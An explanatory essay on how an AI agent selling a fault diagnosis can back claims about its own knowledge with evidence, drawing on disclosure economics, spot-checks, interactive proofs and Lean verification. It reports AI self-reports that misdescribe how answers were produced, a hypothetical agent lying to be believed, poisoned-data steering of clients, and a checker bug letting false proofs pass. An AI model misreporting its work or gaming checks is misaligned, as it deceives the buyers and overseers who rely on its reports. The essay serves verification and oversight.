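# What an AI System Can Honestly Certify About Its Own Knowledge to a Skeptical Counterparty

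## A claim about one's own knowledge and a listener who does not trust it

AI systems built on language models often make self-reports, which are statements about their own knowledge, confidence, sources, actions or inner workings. For example, a chatbot might say that it is fairly confident in an answer, or a coding agent might report that it ran the tests and they passed. People who trust the system can accept these reports as given. A listener who has no reason to trust it needs evidence, because the system may be mistaken and the company behind it may profit from being believed. Some self-reports can be backed by evidence that would sway such a listener, but others can't, however sincere they sound.

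Consider a sale. Agent B works for an online shop whose payment service failed for two hours one evening. The shop has put 40 log files, the running records that its servers keep, into a shared folder. Agent A, which a different company operates, offers to tell B why the service failed, for a price. A makes six claims:

1. I know the cause.
2. I am 90% sure.
3. I got it from log file 7 and the vendor's manual.
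4. I read all 40 files.
5. I have not seen the highest price you would pay.
6. I am model M.

A is the claimant, and B is the skeptic, who does not accept a self-report without evidence. B's attitude is reasonable because a program that had opened none of the files could print the same six sentences. B would like a certificate for each sentence, meaning evidence with a checking procedure that honest claimants usually pass and dishonest ones rarely pass.

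AI agents can diagnose failures like this one well, but not reliably. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, collected 90 recorded failures in online services and asked AI systems to name the component at fault. Three simple set-ups that left the reasoning to the model put a true culprit first in 65 to 77% of cases on mid-priced models, compared with 5.5% for random guessing. A stronger model with a coding tool reached 87%. Such an agent's claim to know the cause is therefore good evidence, but it is still wrong in roughly 13 to 35% of cases. Accuracy can also vary between runs. One weaker model, run three times on the same 90 cases with the same tool, scored 62%, 69% and 76%.

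One of these claims can also be true when another is false. The strongest agents in that comparison queried only about 12% of the components on average, so a correct diagnosis (claim 1) is poor evidence that A read everything (claim 4). A correct diagnosis also doesn't establish the reasoning behind it, so B could get a true answer from A along with a false account of how A reached it. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) cites results from the OpenRCA 2.0 benchmark, in which 76.0% of agents identified a correct faulty service but only 61.5% followed a verified path from the fault to the symptoms.

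### Inside agent A

A language model is a program that takes in a text and computes the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Other software picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The answer is therefore a sample, and asking the same question again can produce a different one.

A language model's weights are billions of numbers that are fixed by training and stay the same from one question to the next. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular text, called the context, which includes the instructions, the conversation so far, and any pasted documents. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as a function, f(p) → a, that takes a prompt p and returns an answer a. Nothing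 carries over between calls. A chatbot seems to remember the last question only because its software sends the earlier conversation along with the new question.

An agent wraps the model in a second program called the harness. The harness builds the prompts, carries out the model's requests to use tools (open a file, query a database, run some code) and puts the results back into the context. It usually keeps a transcript of these steps. Many harnesses also keep a memory, a store of notes that they can feed back to the model in later calls.

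This matters for claim 4 because the model may write "I read all 40 files" in a call that does not contain all the files. Forty log files may not fit into one context, so a harness may have replaced the first thirty with a summary. The sentence is then based on the summary, or only on the fact that people who offer a diagnosis tend to write such sentences.

Different parties see different parts of all this, and the parts last for very different lengths of time.

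| Part of A | Who can normally see it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer of the model, or anyone if the developer publishes them | Long, though the developer may switch to a new version |
| Activations | Whoever runs the hardware, with recording already switched on | Until the next computation overwrites them |
| Context | A's operator and whoever serves the model | One request, unless someone logs it |
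| Transcript and tool records | A's operator; the operator of a tool may hold a separate record | As long as someone keeps them |
| Memory | A's operator | Changes as the agent works |
| Output | B as well | As long as B keeps it |

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) studies how to investigate an AI system after something has gone wrong, including how quickly the evidence decays. It sorts investigators by what they can access. White-box access covers the weights and training data, grey-box access covers the logs, prompts and tool traces of a deployed system, and black-box access covers only inputs, outputs and outward behaviour. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses "grey-box" differently, to mean limited access to internals such as activations. The most useful observation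 in *AI Forensics* is that the party harmed often has the least access, because short-lived evidence is available only to someone who arranged beforehand to record it, and durable evidence mostly stays with the developer.

B is in the black-box position, and the usual way of connecting agents keeps it there. A2A is a protocol through which agents from different companies hand each other work. Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0* that the protocol treats the agent on the other end as opaque, so its tools, memory, model and internal plan stay hidden. B would receive a "card" that describes A, then messages, status updates, and whatever the task produced. The card does not help B much, since it is another self-report, written by A's own side.

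### Four things that "it knows" can mean

Scholars disagree about whether language models know anything. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, note that some philosophers deny that such systems have justified beliefs of the human kind. They prefer a functional view, on which an output can count as justified if the system reliably tracks the truth. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) takes a middle position, arguing that models can have "tacit knowledge", a notion from the philosopher Martin Davies that concerns the causal structure behind behaviour. B does not have to settle this dispute, because it is paying for a correct explanation and does not need A to have a mind.

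Engineers mostly use a cruder definition, under which a model knows a fact if it correctly answers the corresponding question. *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025) describes this definition as the most common one. Even this definition needs to be applied with care, because a model may answer differently when asked again. *KScope* (2025) therefore looks at the set of answers that a model supports for a question, and checks whether the set is consistent and whether it contains the correct answer. One of its five categories is "consistent wrong knowledge", in which a model would give B the same mistaken cause every time B asked.

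The bigger problem with the definition is that it leaves out where the answer came from. Suppose the clock on the shop's payment server was six minutes slow, and this caused the failure. Log file 7 contains an error code from the payment vendor, which the vendor's manual defines as a rejected time stamp. A's "I know the cause" could then draw on four different things.

The manual may have been on the public web when the developer trained the model, so that the fact is stored in the model's weights and it can explain the error code without a document. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) tests for this kind of knowledge by putting the question to a model without the accompanying passage, to see whether it can still answer. Anyone with access to the same model can repeat the test. But there is no record of reading to inspect, because the model did not read the manual that evening. If A's grasp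 of the code comes from training, then "I got it from the vendor's manual" is at best half true.

The line in log file 7 is in the model's context. It is private to the shop, so the model is very unlikely to have seen it in training. Knowledge that comes from the context should disappear when someone removes the file and change when someone edits it. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) bases an experiment on the idea that editing the context should change the answer. It gives a model statements that contradict its training, such as that Paris is the capital of Italy, and records whether the continuation follows the statement, the training or neither.

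The results of such tests are harder to interpret than they seem. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, cites studies in which models often ignored supplied text that conflicted with what they had learned. But *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment on six models in which the mere presence of a passage, relevant or not, led them to disregard the trained answer in over 60% of cases. So if A's model fails to explain the error code when given unrelated text, B cannot conclude that the explanation was missing from the weights.

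**The result of a tool call.** A might have run a command that compared the server's clock with a reference clock. The result arrives as text in the context, and to the model it looks the same as a line that somebody typed in by hand or that the model made up in the style of a command's output. A real tool call differs in what happened outside the model, where another machine answered a request at a certain moment and may have kept its own record of doing so.

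A may have worked out that the slow clock caused the failure by combining facts, even if no document says so. There is good evidence that models do this. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers asked the company's model Claude for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found internal patterns for "Dallas is in Texas" and then for "the capital of Texas is Austin". When they swapped the Texas pattern for a California one, the answer changed to Sacramento, which shows that the model used the middle step to reach its answer.

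B cannot perform that operation because it needs the activations, but B can pose new problems of the same type. A's answers should help show whether it has an ability that carries over or only a stored fact about one failure. Asking A to describe its method is a much weaker test. Van Duijn and colleagues discuss a "knowing-doing gap", in which a model writes out the right algorithm for a problem and then makes mistakes when it tries to follow it.

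A realistic diagnosis draws on all four sources. In the clock example, the meaning of the code might come from the weights, the code itself from the context, the six minutes from a tool call, and the conclusion from A's ability to combine them. It would help B to ask about each part separately, because evidence for one part usually has no bearing on the rest.

### Who does the certifying

The simplest assurance a model can offer is its own statement that it knows something, but there is a specific reason to discount that statement. A model learns to write by predicting human text, which is full of people explaining how they know things. To predict those explanations well, the model has to learn when people give them, and it can learn that without consulting its own weights, context or activations.

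A model's account of how it produced an answer can be false. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini to write a short poem about elephants and describe how it wrote it. Gemini claimed to have "read the poem aloud several times", which it had no means of doing. In the Anthropic study, Claude correctly added 36 and 59 to get 95. When asked how, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1, but its activations showed two parallel routes, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other determining the last digit. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people wrote but had to find its own way of doing it. These cases don't prove that every self-report is imitation, though *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) finds the evidence for real self-monitoring weaker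 than some experimenters had concluded.

The owner is a different kind of certifier, and A may have two owners. The company that operates A holds the transcript, the prompts and the memory. The developer of model M holds the weights and, if it also serves the model, can say which version answered. Owners can give B records, or in some cases mathematical proofs about those records, and neither depends on what the model says about itself. But the operator is also the seller, so a log that it alone has kept, and could have edited before showing it to B, persuades B only a little more than the six sentences did.

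That leaves third parties, such as an auditor, the operator of a tool that A called, or the maker of the chip on which the model ran. They have less to gain from the sale, but they also tend to know less. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most outside evaluations currently rely on black-box access, so the evaluator can see only about as much as B can. Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate the problem with a hypothetical incident in which an assistant at a financial firm starts to steer clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's developer can trace the behaviour to poisoned training examples with high confidence, and the firm can reconstruct the path through its own logs with medium confidence. The outside regulator, arguably the most neutral of the three, reaches only a low-confidence finding, and then learns that the developer has already updated the model.

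B can sometimes check a claim against the shop's own records. The shop owns the folder with the 40 log files, so its file server can record which ones A downloaded. If A downloaded only twelve and had no other way to get the rest, B can tell that claim 4 is false without taking anyone's word for it. If A downloaded all 40, B knows that the files reached A's operator, but only the operator or whoever serves the model could have recorded whether their text reached the model.

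## What makes a statement a certificate

A self-report can be true, honest, calibrated or certified, and it can have any one of these properties without the others. For example, an agent that opened only 12 of 40 log files can honestly but falsely report that it read them all, if its harness gave the model a summary headed "all 40 files".

A report is true if things are as it describes. "The payment server's clock was slow" is true if the clock was slow, no matter who says it or why. A report is honest if the speaker believes it, which for a language model can simply mean that the report agrees with the information the model uses in the rest of its work. Calibration is a property of a series of reports, so B cannot judge it from one sale. A's "I am 90% sure" is calibrated if about nine in ten of the diagnoses A gives with that figure turn out right. A report is certified if it comes with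 a certificate, such as the file server's record of what A's operator downloaded.

Honesty is neither necessary nor sufficient for certification. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) mentions a doctor who knows that he is the best in existence but has no affordable way to prove it to a patient, so his honest claim can't be certified. Now suppose A's own analysis points to a full disk, but A blames the clock because it expects B to believe that explanation. B compares the clock with a reference clock and finds it six minutes slow. A's statement is now certified, even though A lied. *Evidence in Games and Mechanisms* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2025) defines evidence as "hard information that establishes facts regardless of the incentives of the presenter". With such evidence, B can deal with a seller whose character it knows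 nothing about.

### The skeptic's argument

B's attitude to A's six sentences rests on a short argument:

1. A system that lacked the knowledge could produce the same words.
2. B sees only the words.
3. So the words should not move B.

This is nearly right, but "could" is too weak. What matters is how often a system without the knowledge would produce the words, compared with a system that has it. The odds form of Bayes' rule makes this exact:

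P(knows | words) / P(does not know | words) = P(knows) / P(does not know) × P(words | knows) / P(words | does not know)

The left side is B's odds after hearing the words. The first fraction on the right is B's odds beforehand, and the last fraction is the likelihood ratio. If agents of both types say "I know the cause" in 95% of sales, the ratio is 0.95/0.95 = 1, and B's odds don't change. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls such a signal neutral.

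Suppose agents who know the cause claim to know it in 90% of sales, and agents who don't know it make the same claim in 60%. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so a listener who thought there was a 50% chance that the agent knew the cause should raise that to 60% after hearing the claim. The argument therefore fails when a speaker is more likely to keep quiet if it doesn't know. But B would need evidence that A behaves this way, and A's operator would earn more if A stopped.

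A certificate has to make one of the two premises false. Some certificates make the first false by requiring a message that only a knowledgeable system is likely to produce. Ben-Porath and colleagues give the example of a woman who may or may not be able to play the piano. She can bang on the keys at random either way, but she can perform a sonata only if she can play, so performing one proves that she can. Proofs of knowledge work the same way.

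In the piano example, a woman who cannot play has no way to prove it, because a pianist could bang on the keys too. A's claim 5, that it has not seen B's highest price, has the same problem, because an agent that had seen the price could behave exactly like one that had not.

Other certificates challenge the second premise by giving B evidence besides A's words, such as the file server's log, a signed record from a tool, or a list of A's past predictions with their outcomes. Penalties again challenge the first premise, because an ignorant system can still say the words but has a reason not to. *Verification Required* (2026) describes a game between two language-model agents in which the speaker is penalized if a perfect check contradicts an explicit claim.

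### How much a passed check is worth

A check's completeness is the probability that a true claim passes, and its soundness error is the probability that a false claim passes. The likelihood ratio of a pass is the completeness divided by the soundness error. With a completeness of 0.98 and a soundness error of 0.02, the ratio is 49, so a pass raises a listener's confidence in the claim from 50% (even odds) to 98% (49 to 1). A failed check would lower it from 50% to 2%.

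The prior still matters a lot. Suppose B advertises for a diagnosis and 100 agents answer, only one of which knows the cause. That agent almost certainly passes the check, but so do about two of the other 99, so an agent that passes knows the cause only about a third of the time. Repeated attempts weaken the check even more. An ignorant agent that can take it 50 times in private, with an independent 2% chance of passing each time, has a 64% chance of getting at least one pass to show B.

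Real checks usually trade one error for the other. Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, tested a check that blocks an answer if the documents retrieved for it contradict it. On a public set of questions, the check caught every contradiction planted by the experiment, for an observed soundness error of zero, and wrongly blocked 6.4% of the time, for a completeness of 93.6%. A simpler check based on text similarity wrongly blocked at least 26.6% of the time when set to catch every planted contradiction. The zero soundness error applies only to planted contradictions, and the check can't catch a wrong answer that agrees with wrong documents.

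Sometimes B can calculate the soundness error in advance. Suppose A never opened 10 of the 40 log files, and B asks one question about each of five files that it picks at random. A escapes only if all five are among the 30 that it did open, which has a probability of

30/40 × 29/39 × 28/38 × 27/37 × 26/36 ≈ 0.22.

If A skipped ten files, five questions would expose it 78% of the time, and ten questions 96% of the time. If B started out 50% confident that A had read every file, and the only alternative was that A had skipped ten, five correct answers would raise B's confidence to about 82%. Spot-checks are much less effective at catching small gaps. An agent that skipped one file would pass five questions seven times out of eight.

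These figures assume that A can answer a question if and only if it opened the file beforehand. B should therefore close the folder before asking, or A can open the file when the question arrives. The answers also have to be hard to guess. If A can guess one answer in four correctly, five questions expose it only 66% of the time.

A check's remaining weakness is its trust base, everything the skeptic must still take on trust for the certificate to count. The trust base for a log kept by A's operator includes the operator. Suppose a check has the good numbers given above, but one ignorant seller in ten can forge a pass. The effective soundness error is then about 0.12 instead of 0.02, and a pass raises a prior of 50% to 89% instead of 98%. Improving the check itself would then hardly help B, because most false passes come from forgery.

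Koomullil's certificates are proofs for Lean, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. An auditor can recheck one without the model's weights, prompts or random seeds, and so doesn't need to trust the model. Koomullil sorts what the auditor must still trust into four tiers: the axioms of the proof checker, mathematical results not yet formalized in the required form, cryptographic assumptions, and judgements about natural language by a person or another model. Further formal work can remove the second and third tiers. The fourth remains because no proof establishes that a program has understood a sentence correctly. Koomullil also conjectures that, without labelled data from outside, no system can prove that its own confidence scores are calibrated. For claim 2, this would mean that B always has to trust someone's record of which diagnoses turned out right.

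### Cheap talk

Economists call talk cheap when it costs the speaker nothing and the listener cannot verify it. In such a game, the speaker has the same messages available whatever the facts are (Titova and Zhang 2025, *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*). Cheap talk can still carry information if the two sides want similar things. In the model in *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford 1982), the speaker in effect reports only the range in which the truth lies, and under further assumptions the listener does better as the two sides' preferences become more similar.

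An example shows why B can believe a range but not an exact figure. Suppose a repair will take between 0 and 100 hours, with every length equally likely. A knows the length, and B will budget for the length it expects. A wants a budget as close as possible to 10 hours more than the job needs. If B believed exact figures, A would add 10 hours. B would learn to subtract them, and A would then add more. But A can credibly say whether the job will take less or more than 30 hours. B would budget 15 hours for a short job and 65 for a long one. At exactly 30 hours, A would like a budget of 40, which is halfway between the two, so A prefers the "short" budget below that point and the "long" one above it. If A wanted 25 extra hours or more, even this rough report would not be credible.

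A's interests are further from B's in the sale than in the repair example. A wants B to buy the diagnosis whether it is right or wrong, so A would like B to believe the same message in either case. Ben-Porath and colleagues point out that a speaker who wants the same outcome in every case cannot credibly convey information without evidence. Most sellers, lawyers and job applicants are in this position.

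### Why silence is bad news, and when it isn't

Once evidence is available, B can learn something even from an agent that shows none. In Grossman's example, a seller knows how many apples, from 0 to 100, are in a box. He may say as little as he likes but cannot lie. If he says "at least six", the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, the buyer should conclude that the box is empty.

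Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* illustrates the steps with students whose grade averages are spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0. Suppose that at first only students above 3.8 show their grades. The rest average 2.9, and employers treat them all as 2.9. Everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 then gains by showing their grades. The remaining students average 2.45, so those above 2.45 show their grades as well, and so on down to the bottom. In Milgrom's version, a salesman discloses everything because the buyer adopts "extreme skepticism" and assumes the worst about whatever the salesman withholds.

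If this reasoning applied to AI agents, B's problem would be much easier. Suppose every agent held a certified score for its past diagnoses and could show it for free. B could treat any agent that showed no score as the worst on the market, so the decent ones would all show theirs without a law requiring it.

The reasoning depends on several conditions, however, and some are doubtful here. The buyer must already be suspicious. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) argues that users of AI tend to conflate cheap talk with checkable disclosure, which gives firms an incentive to improve the cues of trustworthiness instead. Showing the proof must also have no drawback. If it were as bad for Smith's students as losing 0.3 grade points, those below 2.6 would stay silent. Milgrom also concedes that his buyer can, in effect, verify the statement "I have reported everything I know",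 which B can't do with A.

The listener's response also has to be fine-grained. Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2026), in *Withholding Verifiable Information*, describe a buyer who takes the seller's full package if she expects its quality to be at least 0.75, on a scale where every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. In the simplest case, where the seller profits only from the full package, he can make the sale by proving only that the quality is above 0.5, because the average above 0.5 is 0.75. A seller whose quality is 0.9 gains nothing by proving more, and sellers between 0.5 and 0.75 also make the sale because the buyer can't distinguish them from him. B is in a similar position if its only choice is whether to buy the diagnosis. Full disclosure is still an equilibrium if the buyer assumes the worst, but it is no longer the only one.

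The most important failure for A comes from *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985), which asks why managers withhold news that would move the share price but not the company's earnings. In the model that grew out of this work, some managers have no evidence to show, and outsiders cannot tell them apart from managers who are hiding something. Suppose a fifth of Smith's students, good and bad alike, have lost their transcripts. By Smith's formula, employers will then rate every silent student at about 2.62. Students below 2.62 gain by hiding among those who lost their transcripts. A student with a 3.9 average and no transcript also gets 2.62, a rating lowered by the students who are hiding.

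### The agent that knows but cannot prove it

A may be in the same position as that student. Its diagnosis may be right and its confidence justified, but proving this would require activations that nobody recorded or a log that its operator refuses to release.

Suppose half of all agents know the cause. If no agent can prove it, B gives each a 50% chance of knowing. Now suppose 70% of the agents who know can show a certificate, and ignorant agents never can. The agents that show nothing are then the 15% of all agents who know but lack proof and the 50% who don't know, so B should give each of them a 23% chance of knowing (15/65). An agent without a certificate has lost more than half its credibility because some of its competitors can now prove what they know, though nothing about the agent itself has changed. B is treating it fairly, since 23% is the correct figure given B's information.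 As proof becomes more common, an honest agent without any will find it harder to sell what it knows.

Ben-Porath and colleagues describe work by Chade and Pram on college entrance exams, in which students who expect to do badly don't take the exam. These students prefer a rule that requires everyone who takes the exam to reveal their score, because otherwise universities can't distinguish them from students who took it and hid a bad result. A similar rule for AI agents, requiring operators to publish every test they run, would help agents that nobody has tested.

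In the other remedy, which is Grossman's, a seller who cannot prove quality offers a warranty on some later event that both sides can observe, such as a breakdown. Suppose A charges $100 and promises to pay $300 if the diagnosis turns out wrong. An agent that is right 90% of the time earns $70 per sale on average, while one that is right 20% of the time loses $140. In Grossman's model, a complete warranty leaves the buyer equally well off whatever the quality, so she doesn't need to learn it. Similarly, B would still not know whether A knew the cause, but would no longer need to. The warranty's trust base is whatever makes B confident that A's operator will pay.

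### No wider than the check

To certify something honestly, A must claim no more than the check establishes. According to Ben-Porath and colleagues, a piece of evidence proves that the speaker belongs to the set of all those who could have presented it. For example, a deed with someone's name on it proves that the person has either owned a house or obtained a forged document. A claim is narrow enough if it is true of everyone in that set. If the check has a soundness error, the claim must be true of everyone who would be likely to pass, and A must state the error rate along with it.

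"I read all 40 files" fails this test if the only evidence is the file server's log, because an agent whose model saw only a summary could have produced the same log. "My operator downloaded all 40 files" passes if B trusts its own server. If A also answers five random questions correctly, it can add that an agent with ten unopened files would have had about a 22% chance of doing the same.

Even a formal proof establishes only that an output meets a stated specification. Koomullil calls this computational verification and separates it from semantic verification, which would establish that a diagnosis is correct. Koomullil attempts only the first. In one experiment, an agent had to prove that each action met a list of written conditions before carrying it out. This blocked 67% of the planted unsafe actions, compared with 28% for a simple list of forbidden commands. The rest got through because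 the written conditions did not cover them. The agent had correctly certified that those actions met the conditions, but a claim that they were safe would have been false.

A narrow claim can also mislead by what it leaves out. Titova and Zhang require a verifiable message to contain the truth, but it need not contain the whole truth, so A could certify that the clock was slow and not mention a second fault. B's best protection is to specify beforehand which facts the certificate must cover, and to treat a missing fact as a bad sign if A could easily have included it.

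## Proving that one knows something

The simplest way for A to prove it knows something is to answer a question whose answer B can check. If A says the payment server's clock is six minutes slow, B can check this against a reference clock in a few seconds, though A may have searched thousands of log lines to find the fault. To test whether the slow clock caused the failure, B can set the clock on a copy of the server six minutes slow and see whether the vendor rejects its payments.

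### When checking is cheaper than finding

This method works best when an answer is much easier to check than to find. Someone looking for the factors of 8,633 may have to try 24 primes, but a single multiplication confirms that 89 × 97 is right.

Checking an analysis can also take less data than doing it. Suppose A analyses customer records by asking a long series of statistical questions, choosing each one based on the answers so far. A then needs a large sample to avoid mistaking accidents of the sample for real patterns. B receives the finished list of questions and answers, so it can test them all at once on a small sample of its own. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (Ngo and Kim, 2026) proves that for k questions, A's sample has to grow roughly with the square root of k, but B's only with the logarithm of k. For a million questions, those factors are 1,000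 and about 20 (using base 2). B doesn't save computing time, since it has to retrace the whole analysis.

An answer can take a lot of work to check if it depends on thousands of human judgements, such as whether each clause of a contract is acceptable. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) cites a proof that no shortcut works for every computation of this kind. If A claims that none of 10,000 log entries is suspicious, one suspicious entry makes the claim false, so B may have to look at all of them.

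B can do better if the conclusion is robust, meaning that it would still hold if a small share of A's judgements were wrong. Suppose A's conclusion holds as long as at least 99% of its 10,000 judgements are right. If more than 1% are wrong, 300 random checks will find a wrong one about 95% of the time, and 300 would also be enough for ten million judgements. However, later questions may depend on earlier answers, so A could change the earlier ones once it sees what B is checking. One of Chen and colleagues' protocols therefore requires A to send a checksum of its answers at the start. These guarantees also assume that B carries out each check correctly, which a tired engineer reading log entries may not do. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), most work on verifying model outputs either makes this assumption or uses verification only to train a model.

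### What it means to know a secret

Cryptographers have an exact definition of knowledge that does not mention minds or beliefs. It grew out of a 1985 paper by Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff on interactive proofs, in which a prover tries to convince a verifier by answering its questions. Bellare and Goldreich gave the definition its standard form in 1992. A prover knows a secret if an efficient program, called a knowledge extractor, could recover the secret by running the prover and using its answers. The extractor may save the prover's state, send it a question, then restore the state and send a different question.

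Some provers pass by luck, so the definition includes a knowledge error, κ. If a prover convinces the verifier with probability p greater than κ, the extractor's expected time to succeed must be at most a fixed polynomial (in the length of the public input) divided by p − κ. Extraction may take a long time when p is only slightly above κ, but the prover still counts as knowing.

In Schnorr's protocol, A proves that it knows the secret exponent behind a public value. In this example, the base is 2, and all powers and products are remainders after division by 23. Since 2¹¹ = 2048 leaves a remainder of 1, the powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps, so arithmetic on exponents uses remainders after division by 11. A's secret exponent is 7, and its public value is 13, the remainder of 2⁷ = 128.

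1. A picks a random number, r = 5, and sends 2⁵ = 32, which leaves 9.
2. B picks a challenge from 0 to 10, say 3.
3. A responds with r + 3 × 7 = 26, which leaves 4 after division by 11.
4. B checks that 2⁴ equals 9 × 13³. Both sides come to 16, so A passes.

If B had picked challenge 1 instead, A would have responded with 5 + 7 = 12, which reduces to 1. This response also passes, because 2¹ and 9 × 13 both reduce to 2.

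An extractor would collect both responses by restoring A to its state just after step 1. The random r is the same in both, so subtracting one from the other cancels it and leaves 4 − 1 = (3 − 1) × secret, modulo 11. Twice the secret therefore leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 11, and the only number from 0 to 10 that fits is 7. B can't do this in a real conversation, because A answers only one challenge for each first message.

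Someone who doesn't know the secret can prepare for one challenge by working backwards. A cheat who guesses that the challenge will be 3 can choose the response 8 first and calculate that the matching first message is 6. This passes if B picks 3, which happens one time in eleven. A cheat who could answer two different challenges to the same first message would have enough information to calculate the secret. With numbers this small, B could find the secret, 7, by trying every exponent. Real systems use numbers so large that neither guessing nor searching is practical.

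The proof depends on the public value 13, which determines in advance which secret is correct. Most factual knowledge has no such value to check against. Suppose A claims to know who installed the payment server. B can ask for the name, but cannot check it without a trustworthy record, and if B has that record, it no longer needs A. One exception is a document whose owner has published a short fingerprint computed from its text. A can then prove that it has the document, even without showing it, which is useful for selling information. But this does not prove that what the document says is true.

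### Proofs that travel with the output

Mathematical logic lets B check a wider range of things. In 1997 the computer scientist George Necula published proof-carrying code, a method for running programs from strangers. The computer's owner first publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may read only certain parts of memory. The stranger sends a program with a proof that it obeys the policy. The owner's software works out from the program what has to be proved, checks the proof, and runs the program only if the proof is valid. If someone alters the program on the way, either the check fails or the altered program still obeys the policy. The owner has to trust the policy and the checking software, but not the stranger.

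Kommuru, Khanvilkar and Parekh (2026), in *ProofSketcher*, divide the work in the same way for mathematics. A language model writes an outline of a proof, and a small checker expands it into steps that each need a formal justification. They warn that the software translating between formats must preserve meaning and is a common source of subtle errors.

Koomullil applies the idea to answers in ordinary language. One of his examples is a medical assistant that reports 95% support for a recommendation, although the drug's label contradicts one of its claims. In his system, language models split the answer into claims and judge whether the retrieved documents support or contradict each one. Lean then verifies that the total weight of the contradicted claims is below a set limit. If that weight is too high, the system can drop claims and return the passing set with the greatest total weight.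 Lean does not check the splitting or the judging, so a model that misreads the drug label can still produce a valid certificate.

Even in pure mathematics, a formal statement may not mean what its readers think it means. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Xena. Fermat's Last Theorem holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. A natural way to write this in Lean produces a false statement, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would notice that mistake when nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous, because Lean will accept the proof.

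Finding such mistakes can take a lot of work. In October 2026 the AI company Axiom announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a very long theorem listing the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He also looked at 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code. In about 38 cases, the code did not state the main theorem of the accompanying paper, and OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

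A valid formal proof may also differ from the explanation that comes with it. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and finds that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. An AI that translates an argument into Lean can change the argument until Lean accepts it. The theorem is then proved, but the original argument may still contain a gap. So if A sends B a formal proof and a readable account of it, the check covers only the formal proof.

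### The Riemann hypothesis

The clearest case of a result that needs no trust in its author is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the mathematician Levent Alpöge released on November 20, 2026. He found the proof, which is 17 million lines of Lean, with Anthropic's Claude. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), using four criteria that Buzzard had published nine days earlier.

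The first is that the formal statement is right. Neither Alpöge nor Claude wrote it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had already described a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis for Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had checked the version there. It takes one line: every point where the zeta function equals zero, apart from the known ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on, has a real part of 1/2.

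The second criterion is that the code compiles, and dozens of people reported that it did. They all got the same export file, a plain record of the proof that cannot run hidden code. The third is that the proved theorem is the one in Mathlib, and two separate tools confirmed this. The fourth is that the proof is valid. To check this, the community ran several proof checkers, including some that outsiders had written in other programming languages.

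Using several checkers was sensible because Lean had recently had a serious bug. According to the release notes for Lean 4.32.2 (2026), a malicious program could get Lean's core checker to accept a proof of any statement, even a false one. The developers fixed this in July 2026. An independent checker, nanoda, did not share the bug but had a different one, and the researcher who found the Lean bug showed that a single proof could exploit both. Each additional checker makes such an attack harder. Two of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof also come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, assuming the usual axioms of set theory.

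The check was fast for a proof of this size. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that the export is about 62 gigabytes. The fastest checker accepted it in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and nanoda took about 28 minutes on 80. Most readers don't have such a machine, so they rely on the people who ran the checks. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), on the blog Proofs and Prompts, the mathematician Benjamin Friedman argues that believing a result because Lean accepted it is basically an appeal to authority. That is fair, but the authority here is a large group of people who worked separately and didn't have to trust Alpöge or Claude, and any doubter with a big enough computer can join them.

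### Models that prove their own answers

Claude's proof was a single enormous effort. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) tried instead to train a model to give a proof with every answer. They call a model self-proving if, on questions drawn from a given distribution, it usually gives a right answer and convinces a fixed verifier that the answer is right. People write the verifier by hand and prove that it rejects wrong answers with high probability, no matter who is trying to convince it.

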